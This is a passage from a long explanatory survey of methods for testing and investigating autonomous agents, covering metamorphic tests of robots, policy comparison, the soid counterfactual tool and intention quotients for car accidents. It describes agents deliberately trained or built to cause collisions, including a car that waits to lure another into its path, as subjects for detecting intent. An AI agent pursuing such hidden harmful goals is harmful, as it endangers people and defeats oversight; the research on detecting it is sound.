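Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half detected by each method. The failures that only the goal check detected were mostly unfinished tasks or actions in the wrong order. The relations also exposed collisions, jerky movements and needlessly long paths. Valle and colleagues chose the sample partly for variety, so it doesn't show how common each kind of failure is.

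Adding an irrelevant object disturbed the robots most, producing the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the 0.3-metre threshold. The relation for "Don't pick the apple" is easier to satisfy than it should be, because it only requires a different path. A robot that ignored the word "don't" and picked up the apple by a roundabout route would pass.

### Shorter routes by way of a detour

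In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) look for decisions that get an agent to its goal inefficiently. In one of their examples, a simulated household robot took 367 steps to find a toilet. When they gave it an intermediate goal first, it needed 113 steps in total.

If C is the cost of a route, the detour relation is

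C(A→B) + C(B→C) ≥ C(A→C).

In the experiment, the robot heads for a different object for a quarter as many steps as its original run took, then resumes its task. Wu and colleagues also test three other changes that shouldn't shorten the route. They replace one action halfway through with an unrelated one, narrow the camera's field of view, or alter the room's materials and lighting. They discard any pair in which the robot fails to reach its goal in either case.

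The experiment used four navigation models in simulated homes, with 200 source cases and 200 follow-up cases for each relation. On average, the follow-up run was shorter in 33.6% of pairs for the detour, 20.3% for the replaced action, 36.9% for the narrower view and 37.0% for the changed room. The overall average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other testing methods.

None of these changes moves a wall or the target, so a shorter follow-up run shows that a shorter route was available in the source case too. But the robot often has to search for its target, so a detour may look better only in hindsight. If a ball is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, a robot will search the wrong one first half the time without having chosen badly. Wu and colleagues explain one of their results in a similar way. The robot saw more of the home early in the detour, so it could skip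 a room it had searched in the source case.

The rates are also hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues ran each case once and counted only the follow-up runs that were shorter. If new lighting lengthened routes as often as it shortened them, close to half of the follow-up runs would be shorter. Routes that vary with the lighting, or at random, could therefore produce a rate of 37% even if the source routes were no longer than usual.

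One model's result is harder to explain this way. The model received exact object detections from the simulator, and on short tasks the detour reduced its number of steps in 67.2% of pairs. Because the detour helped so often, the model's usual way of searching probably has a weakness.

### When a violation is a false alarm

A violated relation is evidence of a fault only if the relation holds for the task. *Bug or not Bug?* illustrates this with a calculator. Adding the same number to both inputs leaves their difference unchanged, so the relation "the output stays the same" holds for subtraction. A tester who applied it to addition would get a violation every time, even though the calculator is correct.

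Relations that fail only in rare cases are harder to spot. For example, multiplying two whole numbers from 0 to 9 by a number greater than 1 increases their sum unless both are 0. *Bug or not Bug?* proposes a program that looks for the conditions under which violations occur, so that a tester can recognise such exceptions. It also assumes that a relation that fails on every input doesn't apply to the function. That would be a risky assumption for a learned policy, because a car that should brake earlier on ice but always brakes later would also violate the relation every time.

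A feature that the tester considers irrelevant may also matter. Painting a parked bus yellow could turn it into a school bus, which other traffic may have to stop for. In the robot experiment, the additional object was 10 centimetres from the target, so an arm that took a wider path around it may have acted sensibly. Lighting affected what one of Wu and colleagues' robots could see. The robot needed 149 steps to reach a bed in bright light and 44 in dimmer light, which made the bed stand out. The difference shows a weakness in the robot's vision, but it doesn't show that the robot planned its route badly given what it had seen.

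Policies that act randomly produce false alarms even when the relation is right. Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.9 whether the truck is white or blue. If the tester runs each case once, the two decisions will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In 1,000 pairs she would find about 180 violations, although the colour has no effect. To avoid this, she can run each case many times and compare how often the car brakes. She can also run each source case twice to see how often the decision changes by chance. For a robot, the distance between two such runs shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

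#### Enforcing the missing rule

Another way to check a violation is to remove the inconsistency and see whether the agent does better. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, do this for PAC-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Their program first extracts rules that describe the policy's decisions, such as not going north when a wall blocks the way and no food lies in that direction. It then rotates each rule in 90-degree steps to get the same rule for east, south and west, and forces the policy to obey all four versions.

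If the average reward rises significantly, the policy has a weakness, because it had learned something for one direction that it had not fully learned for the others. If the reward stays the same or falls, the inconsistency was harmless or the relation was wrong.

In six PAC-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. Enforcing a combination of the helpful rules worked better than further training. In the full-size level with capsules, it raised the average reward from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while policies trained for twice as long averaged 1,552.4.

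The results were less clear in five simulated driving environments, where the relations treated lane changes to the left and right as mirror images. Between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness, but random rules did better in three of the five environments. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit these environments well, or that the policies had other kinds of problems. With their significance threshold of 0.05, up to about one in 20 rule sets that make no difference would still appear to reveal a weakness, so the 5% result could be due to chance.

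### Consistent decisions that are all wrong

A car that always starts to respond when a pedestrian is one second away will respond too late to stop at any speed above 5 m/s. At a speed of v m/s, it responds v metres from the pedestrian. With the braking figures used earlier, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop, which is more than v when v is above 5. At 10 m/s, for example, it responds 10 metres away but needs 15 metres to stop.

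The car's decisions are still consistent in all three ways. It ignores the colour of the truck, responds from further away when it is travelling faster, and may well take the shortest route to its destination. To find the fault, the tester has to compare the distance at which the car starts braking with the distance it needs to stop, or show that another policy would have avoided the collision. The tester has to ask further questions about hypothetical cases to find out whether the car brakes late by mistake or on purpose.

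### Showing people where two policies differ

Investigators and buyers may also want to compare two policies, such as a car's software before and after an update. Watching everything both policies do could take hours, and they may behave identically most of the time.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds states in which two agents choose different actions and turns the most important of these disagreements into short video clips. One agent, the leader, controls the run, while the program checks which action the other would choose in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent take over for a few steps, records where it ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which states come up.

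To rank the disagreements, the program compares the last states that the two agents reach. Each agent has learned estimates of how much reward it can expect from a state. The program rescales these so that the two agents' estimates are comparable and adds them to get the state's value, V. The importance of a disagreement is

|V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other agent)|.

Suppose both agents value the leader's last state highly, at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other agent's last state much less, at 0.2 and 0.3. The importance of the disagreement is then (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right but they end up in the same place, the importance is zero. The ranking depends on the agents' estimates, so if neither has learned that a situation is dangerous, a disagreement that leads to it may not appear in the video.

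Amitai and Amir compared these clips with an older method that makes a separate video for each agent, using the states where the agent's best action has the largest advantage over its second-best. Two good agents may behave identically in those states, so their videos can look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere.

In the first study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The three agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For every pair of agents, people who saw where the two disagreed were significantly better at picking the one with the higher score than people who saw separate videos of each. Some of those who saw separate videos thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs.

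The second study had mixed results. The designers had rewarded simulated cars for different things, such as driving fast in the right-hand lane or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and 45 people judged which car showed each trait more strongly. They did significantly better with the disagreement clips for one of the two pairs of cars, mostly because all the clips in one of the separate videos happened to show the distance-keeping car in the right-hand lane. Most participants found both methods equally helpful, and their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods in either study.

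#### Describing a policy by its differences from another

A contrastive explanation describes a policy by how it differs from one the reader already knows. It can be shorter than a complete description, because "same as before" is enough wherever the two policies agree. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such explanations make a policy easier to understand.

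Participants first memorised the policy of a maze player called Alice, who goes up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if her way is blocked. They then predicted what another agent would do at a given position, using a diagram of yes-or-no questions about that position. In the complete version of the diagram, every path ended in an action, such as "go left", whereas in the contrastive version some paths ended in "same as Alice".

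The study varied the size of both the complete and the contrastive explanations. Participants were significantly faster with complete explanations when both were large or when only the contrastive one was. They also found small complete explanations easier than contrastive ones of either size. When the contrastive explanation was the smaller of the two, speed and perceived difficulty didn't differ significantly. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition.

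Contrastive explanations may have been harder to use because people had to keep Alice's policy in mind, although 98% of participants remembered it correctly when asked. The results may not apply to people who find such diagrams difficult, because Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions. The complete explanations also fit on a screen, and a contrastive explanation might still be better for a policy too large to show in full.

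These results are compatible with the Frogger study because the tasks were different. Amitai and Amir asked people to choose between two agents using clips that showed both agents' actions side by side. Narayanan and colleagues asked people to predict one agent's next action while recalling the other policy. Disagreement clips might therefore help a buyer choose between two driving policies without helping her predict what either one will do at a crosswalk.

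## Questioning a decision program about hypothetical cases

After a crash, an investigator usually has one program to examine and wants to know why it decided as it did. Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid for this purpose. The investigator describes a hypothetical case and a possible decision, and soid uses the program's code to prove logically whether the program would have made that decision. The tests in earlier sections mostly rely on sample runs instead. Soid leaves the investigator to judge whether the behaviour was a fault, whereas a test oracle would classify it.

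### From a crash log to a formula

The investigator starts with the log of what the car's software registered. In the crash described earlier, a driverless car entered an intersection while another car was signalling right. The investigator picks the moment the driverless car entered and writes the program's inputs as a list of equations. One gives the other car's position as 1.376 in the simulator's units, and another gives its signal as "right".

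To describe a hypothetical case, she changes an equation, for example by setting the position to 1.250. To describe a family of cases, she replaces the equation with a range, such as 1.0 ≤ position ≤ 1.5. She also excludes the recorded case from the family, so that what happened can't settle a question about what might have happened. If the program stores the position as a 64-bit number, this range contains more than two quadrillion positions, far too many to run one at a time.

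Symbolic execution makes it unnecessary to run them separately. An ordinary run gives every input a value. Symbolic execution leaves some inputs as unknowns and splits the run in two wherever the program could go either way. Suppose the car's program consisted of these rules:

1. If the other car is signalling right, enter.
2. Otherwise, if the other car is more than 20 metres away, enter.
3. Otherwise, wait.

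The program has three paths, one for each rule, and each path covers every input that meets its conditions. Symbolic execution stays manageable because it follows only the paths consistent with the investigator's equations.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver then searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Suppose that in the recorded case the other car was 12 metres away and signalling right. The investigator keeps the distance, lets the signal be left, right or off, and asks whether the car would have entered in every case. The solver searches for a case in which the car waits. It finds one, with the other car signalling left, and returns it as a counterexample, so the answer is no. If she had instead let the distance vary from 25 to 30 metres, the solver would have found no such case, which would prove that the car enters at every distance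 in that range, whatever the signal.

### "Might" and "would" questions

Judson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question:

- A factual question asks whether the program made a certain decision in the recorded case.
- A "might" question asks whether it makes that decision in at least one case in a hypothetical family.
- A "would" question asks whether it makes that decision in every case in the family.

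The difference between "might" and "would" comes from Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. In symbols, let Q be the conditions that define the family, F the recorded case, Π the program's paths and B the decision in question. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the answer to the "might" question is yes if some set of values satisfies

Q ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ B,

and the answer to the "would" question is yes if no set of values satisfies

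Q ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ ¬B.

The questions "Would the car always enter?" and "Might the car ever not enter?" have opposite answers. When the answer to a "might" question is yes or the answer to a "would" question is no, the solver also returns a concrete case.

If the investigator's conditions contradict each other, the family is empty and nothing satisfies the second formula. She would then get a yes whether she asked if the car would always enter or if it would always wait. Asking whether the car might enter and whether it might wait, for the same family, would expose the contradiction, because both answers would be no.

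The answers also contain no frequencies, so a car that waits at one position in the range produces the same two answers as a car that waits at half of them. If the only exception is a case that could never occur on a road, the answer "no" is correct but of little use. The returned example at least lets the investigator notice this and narrow the range.

She also sets a deadline for the decision, because a program could run forever on a new case. Judson and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it fails to decide in time.

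### How each answer shapes the next question

The investigator usually begins with a factual question, such as whether the software decided to move. A yes rules out brake failure as the reason the car entered the intersection. She might then let the other car's position vary and ask whether the driverless car might have stayed where it was. If so, the solver gives her a position of the other car for which the driverless car stays, and she can base her next question on that case. She adds each answer to a list of established facts and decides for herself when to stop and what the facts imply. Judson and colleagues compare this to cross-examining a witness, where a lawyer can follow up on each answer, rather than sending out a questionnaire.

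Such questions can also help divide responsibility between several machines. In another of Judson and colleagues' examples, a turning truck hides a pedestrian from a driverless car. A roadside system mistakes her for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car later identifies her correctly with its own sensors, but too late to avoid hitting her. The investigator asks whether the warning led the car to brake, and whether the car would have braked harder if the warning had correctly identified a pedestrian. If the answer to both questions is yes, this suggests that the roadside system's mistake contributed substantially to the crash. Two negative answers suggest that the warning had little influence on the car, so more of the responsibility lies with the car. Judson and colleagues offer this example as an illustration and don't test it.

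*soid* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) describes the software in more detail, along with a new interface for people who don't write code. The investigator moves a slider to choose a moment in a simulated drive, changes the scene through menus, and asks whether the car "might" or "would" have moved or stopped. The interface then writes the formulas. The evaluation measured how quickly the tool answered but did not test whether lawyers could choose good questions or interpret the answers correctly.

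### Three drivers at an intersection

Judson and colleagues propose two questions to tell apart the reasonable car, the impatient car and the pathological car that looks for crashes, all of which would have acted identically in the recorded case:

1. Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was?
2. If the car had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited?

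The reasonable car entered because it expected the other car to turn, so a different signal could have stopped it. If it had arrived first, it would have had no reason to wait. The impatient car enters in both situations. The pathological car also enters whatever the signal, because entering might cause a crash. If it arrives first, however, it may wait to lure the other car into its path.

| Car | Could another signal have stopped it? | Would it have waited after arriving first? |
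|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Judson and colleagues tested whether the questions could detect purposes that designers had deliberately trained into three simulated cars. The cars ran the same code except for their decision models, which were trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards. The reasonable car received a large penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. The impatient car earned 2,000 points for completing its route and received no penalty for a collision. The pathological car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for completing its route. It also earned 10 points whenever it stopped at the entrance to an empty intersection while other cars were waiting to enter.

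The first question worked as expected. With the other car in its recorded position, only the reasonable car stayed put for some other signal.

The test of the second question was looser than the question itself. It let the turn signal vary as well as the other car's position, which ranged from 1.0 to 1.5, and checked whether the driverless car might stay put in at least one case. For the reasonable car, the answer was yes instead of the predicted no. The answer to the first question had already guaranteed this, because the range includes the recorded position, where a different signal was enough to stop the car. The result therefore doesn't show what the reasonable car does when it arrives first.

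The yes for the pathological car is more informative. At the recorded position it enters regardless of the signal, so it must have waited in a case where the other car was somewhere else. But one such case does not prove that it waits whenever it arrives first. The test still distinguished the cars, because the three pairs of answers were (yes, yes), (no, no) and (no, yes). To check the predicted pair for the reasonable car, an investigator would have to fix the signal at "no turn" and keep the other car outside the intersection.

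#### What a label such as "pathological" means

The two questions separate three candidates that Judson and colleagues chose in advance, but other kinds of car could produce the same answers. For example, a programming error could reverse the right-of-way rule, so that the car enters when it should give way and waits when it should go. The answers would be no and yes, as for the pathological car, although nobody designed or trained this car to crash. To tell this car from the pathological one, the investigator could ask about cases in which waiting can't lead to a collision. The car with the reversed rule would still wait, while a car that waits only to cause a crash would have no reason to.

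Judson and colleagues apply the standard that courts use for people, which is whether the actions are consistent with a purpose. They don't claim to discover a mental state. They expect responsibility to fall on whoever controls the program, such as its manufacturer or owner. They leave open how a court should treat a program whose actions appear aimed at harm because of a software fault, when documents show that the company intended the opposite.

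The answer "impatient" also needs interpretation. Judson and colleagues, who call this car "reckless" in the later paper, note that an emergency could justify its behaviour if a delay would cause more harm than a minor crash.

### Running times

The table shows the results of the crash experiment, in which the tool answered every question. Judson and colleagues averaged each time over ten runs on a workstation, and each range covers the three cars.

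| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Pathological | Time (seconds) | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 1 |
| Would it move for every signal? | No | Yes | Yes | 7.7–7.8 | 3 |
| Might it stay put for some signal? | Yes | No | No | 7.7–7.8 | 3 |
| Would it move for every signal and position in the range? | No | Yes | No | 166–220 | 19 |
| Might it stay put for some signal and position in the range? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 | 19 |
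| With a third car nearby, would it move for every signal? | No | Yes | Yes | 16.5–16.7 | 3 |
| With a third car nearby, might it stay put for some signal? | Yes | No | No | 16.3–16.7 | 3 |

Letting one position vary over a range raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the time from about 8 seconds to between two and five minutes. Most of the extra time went into symbolic execution, which has to work out which branches are possible for every number in the range. Judson and colleagues think this could hinder practical use, since investigators will often want to vary positions and speeds.

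The third car was outside the intersection and did not affect the decision. It added no paths but roughly doubled the time, because the solver had to handle longer formulas. A real street contains many such irrelevant objects.

Judson and colleagues report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly the same time when only the signal varied. When the position also varied, neither kind of question was consistently faster. For the pathological car, the "would" question took 166 seconds and the "might" question took 280. For the impatient car, they took 220 and 139 seconds, respectively.

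### A correct model in a faulty program

A learned model can work correctly inside a program that gives it the wrong inputs. Judson and colleagues show this with a program that estimates a person's health risk. They trained a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a standard set of diabetes data. The program calculates the person's body mass index from their weight and height and passes it to the tree. The calculation is written for kilograms and metres, but the program receives pounds and inches.

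Suppose a person weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, which gives a body mass index of about 35.9. The program divides 250 by 70² without converting the units and gets about 0.05, roughly 700 times too small. The tree then classifies the person as low risk. An investigator who tested only the tree would find nothing wrong, because it correctly classifies the number it receives. Because soid analyses the program as it runs, its answers include the effect of the missing conversion.

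Judson and colleagues used soid to check the case of a person whom the program had wrongly classified as low risk. Soid confirmed in 0.8 seconds that the program had produced this result, and found in 4.0 seconds that some other weight would have led to a high-risk classification.

Judson and colleagues conclude that the weight affected the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to the error. The second answer supports the conclusion about the weight better than the one about the conversion, because a program that included the conversion would also classify the person as high risk at some weight.

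A question with a realistic limit would reveal more. Suppose the tree classifies anyone with a body mass index above 30 as high risk. With the units confused, a person 70 inches tall would have to weigh more than 30 × 70² = 147,000 pounds to cross that threshold. If the investigator asked whether any weight up to 1,000 pounds could produce a high-risk result, the answer would be no, and she would know something was wrong with the calculation.

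### A decision to brake and an avoided crash

Judson and colleagues hold the surroundings fixed while the program decides, so soid establishes what the car would have decided but not whether that decision would have prevented the crash. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian because it classifies her as a shadow, and soid proves that the car would have braked if it had classified her correctly. If she was 12 metres ahead and the car needed 15 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example, it would have hit her anyway.

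Judson and colleagues chose this limit because the outcome of a crash depends on other people and on chance, while the purpose of a decision is easier to see in what the program tries to do. Evidence that a crash was avoidable has to come from elsewhere. In the later version of the intersection experiment, they ran a fourth learned car, trained to drive defensively, in the same simulated scene, and it did not crash. That result is evidence that the collision was avoidable, but it came from the driving simulator, which soid never uses.

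### Access to the code and the log

Judson and colleagues argue that a car's program is in one respect a better witness than a person, because it can't lie. This is true of the program the investigator analyses, but she also has to know that the same program was driving the car. A manufacturer could hand over a different version or an altered log, and the proofs would then be correct but about the wrong program or the wrong case. Judson and colleagues suggest secure logging and cryptographic checks to reduce this risk.

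The program must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. The tool cannot currently analyze a policy that brakes with probability 0.9. The 2024 version handles C programs, and C++ programs that don't use decimal arithmetic. Supporting another language requires a suitable symbolic execution program and code to connect it to soid.

The investigator's choice of questions also matters. Her conditions normally restrict each input separately, so she can set a range for each car's position but can't require one car to be behind the other. Judson and colleagues accepted this restriction to keep the questions simple, although the underlying method allows more complex ones. The tool also can't suggest a feature she hasn't thought to vary.

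### Larger learned models

Many driving policies are neural networks, and soid doesn't yet support deep ones. Deep networks are difficult to analyse partly because they can have so many paths. A common kind of network unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so symbolic execution may have to split the run at every unit. A network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, which is tiny by current standards. The investigator's conditions would rule out many of these paths, but analysing just 19 in the intersection experiment took minutes.

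The 2024 paper describes a possible extension of soid to deep networks, using symbolic execution methods and solvers designed for such networks. Judson's publication list, which runs to 2025, includes no later paper on soid.

An investigator can investigate the same questions about a large network by running it on many sampled cases, but this proves less. A single sampled case in which the car waits shows that it might wait, but even if the car enters in all of them, she still doesn't know that it would enter in every case in the family.

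## Measuring how far the decisions favoured the accident

Soid's answers contain no probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculate how likely the car's policy was to lead to the accident, and compare this with the probabilities under the safest and most dangerous policies it could have followed. If the car's policy is close to the most dangerous one, they say there is evidence of intentional behaviour, but they don't claim to prove intention.

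An agent with perfect knowledge and perfect training that intended a collision would follow a policy that made one as likely as possible. Real agents fall short of this. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that revises the method, gives three reasons: training may stop too early, the agent may have other goals as well, or its training environment may differ from the investigator's model. The method therefore scores the policy on a scale between the policies that make a collision least likely and most likely.

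### Between the safest and the most dangerous policy

For a given state, let P_min and P_max be the lowest and highest probabilities of the accident that any permitted policy achieves, and let P_π be the probability under the agent's own policy. The scope of agency is

σ = P_max − P_min,

and the intention quotient is

ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The scope of agency, σ, measures how much the agent's choices could affect the probability of the accident. The intention quotient, ρ, is 0 for the safest permitted policy and 1 for the most dangerous. If the probability of the accident is 0.1 under the safest policy (P_min), 0.9 under the most dangerous (P_max) and 0.7 under the agent's own policy (P_π), then σ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and ρ is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

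A high quotient means little when the scope is small. Suppose that on sheet ice P_min is 0.90, P_max is 0.94 and P_π is 0.93. The quotient is again 0.75, but σ is only 0.04. If the model is off by 0.01 and P_π is really 0.92, the quotient drops to 0.5. The same error in the first example would lower it only to about 0.74. When σ is 0, the quotient is undefined.

P_min is the quantity that earlier sections called P∗, so it measures avoidability. In the first example, the safest permitted policy would have avoided at least 1 − 0.1/0.7, or about 86%, of the car's crashes. On the sheet ice, the same bound is only about 3%. Both cars have a quotient of 0.75, so the quotient alone doesn't show how avoidable an accident was.

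A low quotient doesn't rule out a fault either. If P_min is 0, P_max is 1 and P_π is 0.14, the quotient is 0.14, but about one run in seven ends in a crash that another permitted policy would have avoided. Whenever ρ is above 0, the state is a fault in the sense defined earlier.

The investigator can also measure how far the policy favoured avoiding the accident. Cano Córdoba proves that this leaves the scope unchanged and changes the quotient from ρ to 1 − ρ, so the investigator can use either measure.

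### From single states to a whole run

The agent may have a lot of influence at some moments of a run and almost none at others. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight the quotient of each state s by its scope of agency. For a run τ,

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s).

The scope of agency of the run, σ(τ), is the ordinary average of σ(s). Here is an invented run with three states:

| State | P_min | P_max | P_π | σ | ρ |
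|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The weighted average is (0.60 + 0.10 + 0) / 1.25 = 0.56, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.33. The car follows the safest policy in the third state, but this barely lowers its score because a crash is almost certain by then.

Since σ(s)ρ(s) equals P_π − P_min, multiplying ρ(τ) by σ(τ) gives how far, on average, the policy raised the probability of the accident above the minimum. In this run the average is 0.70 / 3, or about 0.23.

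P_π depends on everything the policy would do later, so the score doesn't show which decision was bad. Suppose a car drives well until a pedestrian is directly in front of it and then always accelerates. Its quotient may be high at every earlier state that is likely to lead to that moment, so one bad decision can raise the score of the whole run.

The thesis also proposes a definition of when an agent is committed to an outcome. The agent's quotient must stay above a threshold from some step onwards, except at states where the outcome has become very unlikely or almost certain. Every run that ends in the accident meets this definition as printed, because the investigator may choose the last step as the starting point, when the accident has already happened and there is nothing left to check. To be useful, the definition would have to require a starting point at which the agent still had a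 choice.

### The pedestrian study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied the method to their model of the slippery street. They reached a verdict only if the average scope was at least 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counted as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. They treated all other results as inconclusive.

Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them in advance. A criminal trial, for example, might need stricter thresholds than a civil claim.

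The original run had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, so it was inconclusive, but it still provides some evidence about whether the collision was avoidable. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.13, so the car's policy raised the probability of a collision by an average of about 13 percentage points above the minimum. From at least one state in the run, another permitted policy would therefore have made the collision less likely.

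To reach a verdict, Cano Córdoba and colleagues added comparison cases in batches of five. They varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how willing the pedestrian was to step in front of the car, and whether the truck blocked the view. The table shows averages over five repetitions of this procedure.

| Cases, including the original | Average ρ | Average σ | Time (seconds) |
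|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 cases, both averages had reached their thresholds, and the method reported evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

The quotient was above its threshold after the first batch, so the verdict depended on the scope, which only just reached 0.5. The averages in the table imply that the first five added cases had a mean scope of about 0.36 and the later ones had a mean of about 0.57. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they drew all the cases uniformly from the same ranges, so the batches should have similar means. They don't explain the difference.

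They then compared this car with two others in the same scene. The 2023 paper doesn't describe how the three agents were designed, but according to the thesis, Cano Córdoba and colleagues built the first by hand to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The second ignored her position, and the third drove cautiously.

| Agent | Cases | ρ | σ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
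| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The procedure reached its limit of 100 cases without a conclusion about the second agent. More cases would probably not have helped, because the scope was already well above the threshold and the quotient had settled at about 0.53. The original run, by contrast, was inconclusive because the car had too little influence over what happened. The method classes both results as "not enough evidence", but an investigator should report them separately.

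Cano Córdoba suggests that a middling quotient can indicate negligence or recklessness. A driver who wants to hit a pedestrian will wait until she is vulnerable, while a reckless driver drives the same way wherever she is. The second agent's score is consistent with recklessness.

The scores ranked the three agents in the expected order, but the test was limited because it used only one scene and agents designed to behave very differently. The thesis calls the study a "toy example" and suggests that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of what the agents intended.

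### What the added cases show about the accident

In the added cases, the car and the pedestrian move exactly as they did in the recording and only the surrounding conditions change, so every case ends in the same collision. For each state along the way, the program calculates how likely the car's policy would have been to cause a collision from that point on if, for example, the road had been less slippery.

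The 2023 paper calls the variables that change "integral", while the thesis calls them "peripheral" and uses "integral" for the positions and speeds that stay as recorded.

Changing the conditions can reveal a lot about the policy. On very slippery ice, a car trying to hit the pedestrian may be about as likely to hit her as one trying to avoid her, but on a dry road it can be much more likely to. According to the thesis, adding a single case with a large scope of agency can distinguish agents that look almost the same in the original run.

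But adding cases cannot give the car more influence over the original accident, where the scope remains 0.18. Suppose the scope had been only 0.01, and the investigator added 20 cases with a scope of 0.55 and a quotient of 0.9 each. The average scope would be (0.01 + 11) / 21, or about 0.52, and the average quotient would be at least 18/21, or about 0.86. Under the method, these averages would count as evidence of intentional behaviour, even though the car's choices had made almost no difference to the accident. The car might well be dangerous, but the evidence for that would come from the added cases.

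The cases that raise the average scope most tend to be the least like the accident. Cano Córdoba notes that the scope is generally largest when the slippery stretch is short and mild and the truck is out of the way. A verdict that depends on such cases mainly reflects how the car drives in good conditions.

The added cases have a weakness even as evidence about good conditions, because on a dry road the car might have slowed down much earlier and never reached the recorded positions. A policy that avoids dangerous positions but handles them badly could get a high quotient, since the program places it in those positions at the recorded speeds.

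If the recording allows it, the investigator could instead start the original run earlier. Suppose the run has ten states with an average scope of 0.18, and the ten states before it have an average of 0.9. The average over all 20 is 0.54, which is enough for a verdict, and every state belongs to the actual accident. The starting moment therefore affects the verdict on intent as well as the verdict on avoidability.

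### "Or" in the collision condition

Cano Córdoba and colleagues print the following condition for a collision in both the preprint and the conference version of their paper:

|x_p − x_c| ≤ 5 or |y_p − y_c| ≤ 5.

Here x is the position along the street in metres, y is the position across it, and the subscripts p and c stand for the pedestrian and the car. Taken literally, the "or" makes this condition far too broad. If the car and the pedestrian are 40 metres apart along the street but at the same position across it, the second part is true, so this would count as a collision.

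The car's y coordinate is always between 3 and 13, and the pedestrian's ranges from 0 to 15. If she crossed the whole street, she would come within 5 metres of the car's y coordinate at some point, however far away the car was. A car that drove past her while she waited on the pavement would meet the first part of the condition. A "collision" would therefore be very hard to avoid even under the safest policy, and the scope of agency would usually be small.

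The average scopes of 0.50 to 0.64 are hard to reconcile with this. The experiments probably used "and", which requires the car and the pedestrian to be close in both directions at once. The thesis also prints "or", so someone would have to check the code that produced the results. If the code uses "or" too, the scores measure something other than how far the car favoured hitting her.

### High scores without intent

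Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat the agent's unknown beliefs as a basic limit of their method. An agent that intends an outcome must believe its actions are a good way to bring it about, but a policy in a Markov decision process doesn't include beliefs.

The thesis illustrates this with a car whose vision system confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs. In a 30 km/h zone, the car accelerates to 80. Its behaviour looks like deliberate speeding, although the car's goal is to drive as fast as the limit allows.

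Cano Córdoba still considers the result useful for accountability, because the car speeds systematically and other road users are affected the same way whether it misreads the signs or means to speed. That is a good reason to take the car off the road. But the 2023 paper is also meant to help separate manufacturers whose agents harm people intentionally from those whose agents do so negligently or by accident, which requires knowing why the car speeds. An investigator could test the car with signs it reads correctly. If it then obeys a limit of 50, faulty vision is a better explanation than a goal of speeding.

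A programming error can also produce a high quotient, much as the reversed right-of-way rule made a car look pathological. If a car accelerates whenever it should brake for a pedestrian, its policy may be close to the most dangerous one. Conversely, a car designed to hit pedestrians might do so too ineffectively to have a high quotient.

Another goal can have the same effect. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a truck whatever the car does. Driving at full speed may be both the quickest way down the street and the most likely way to hit her. A car whose only goal is to save time would then have a quotient near 1. To tell the two goals apart, the investigator needs cases where they conflict, such as one where the car would have to slow down and wait in order to hit the pedestrian.

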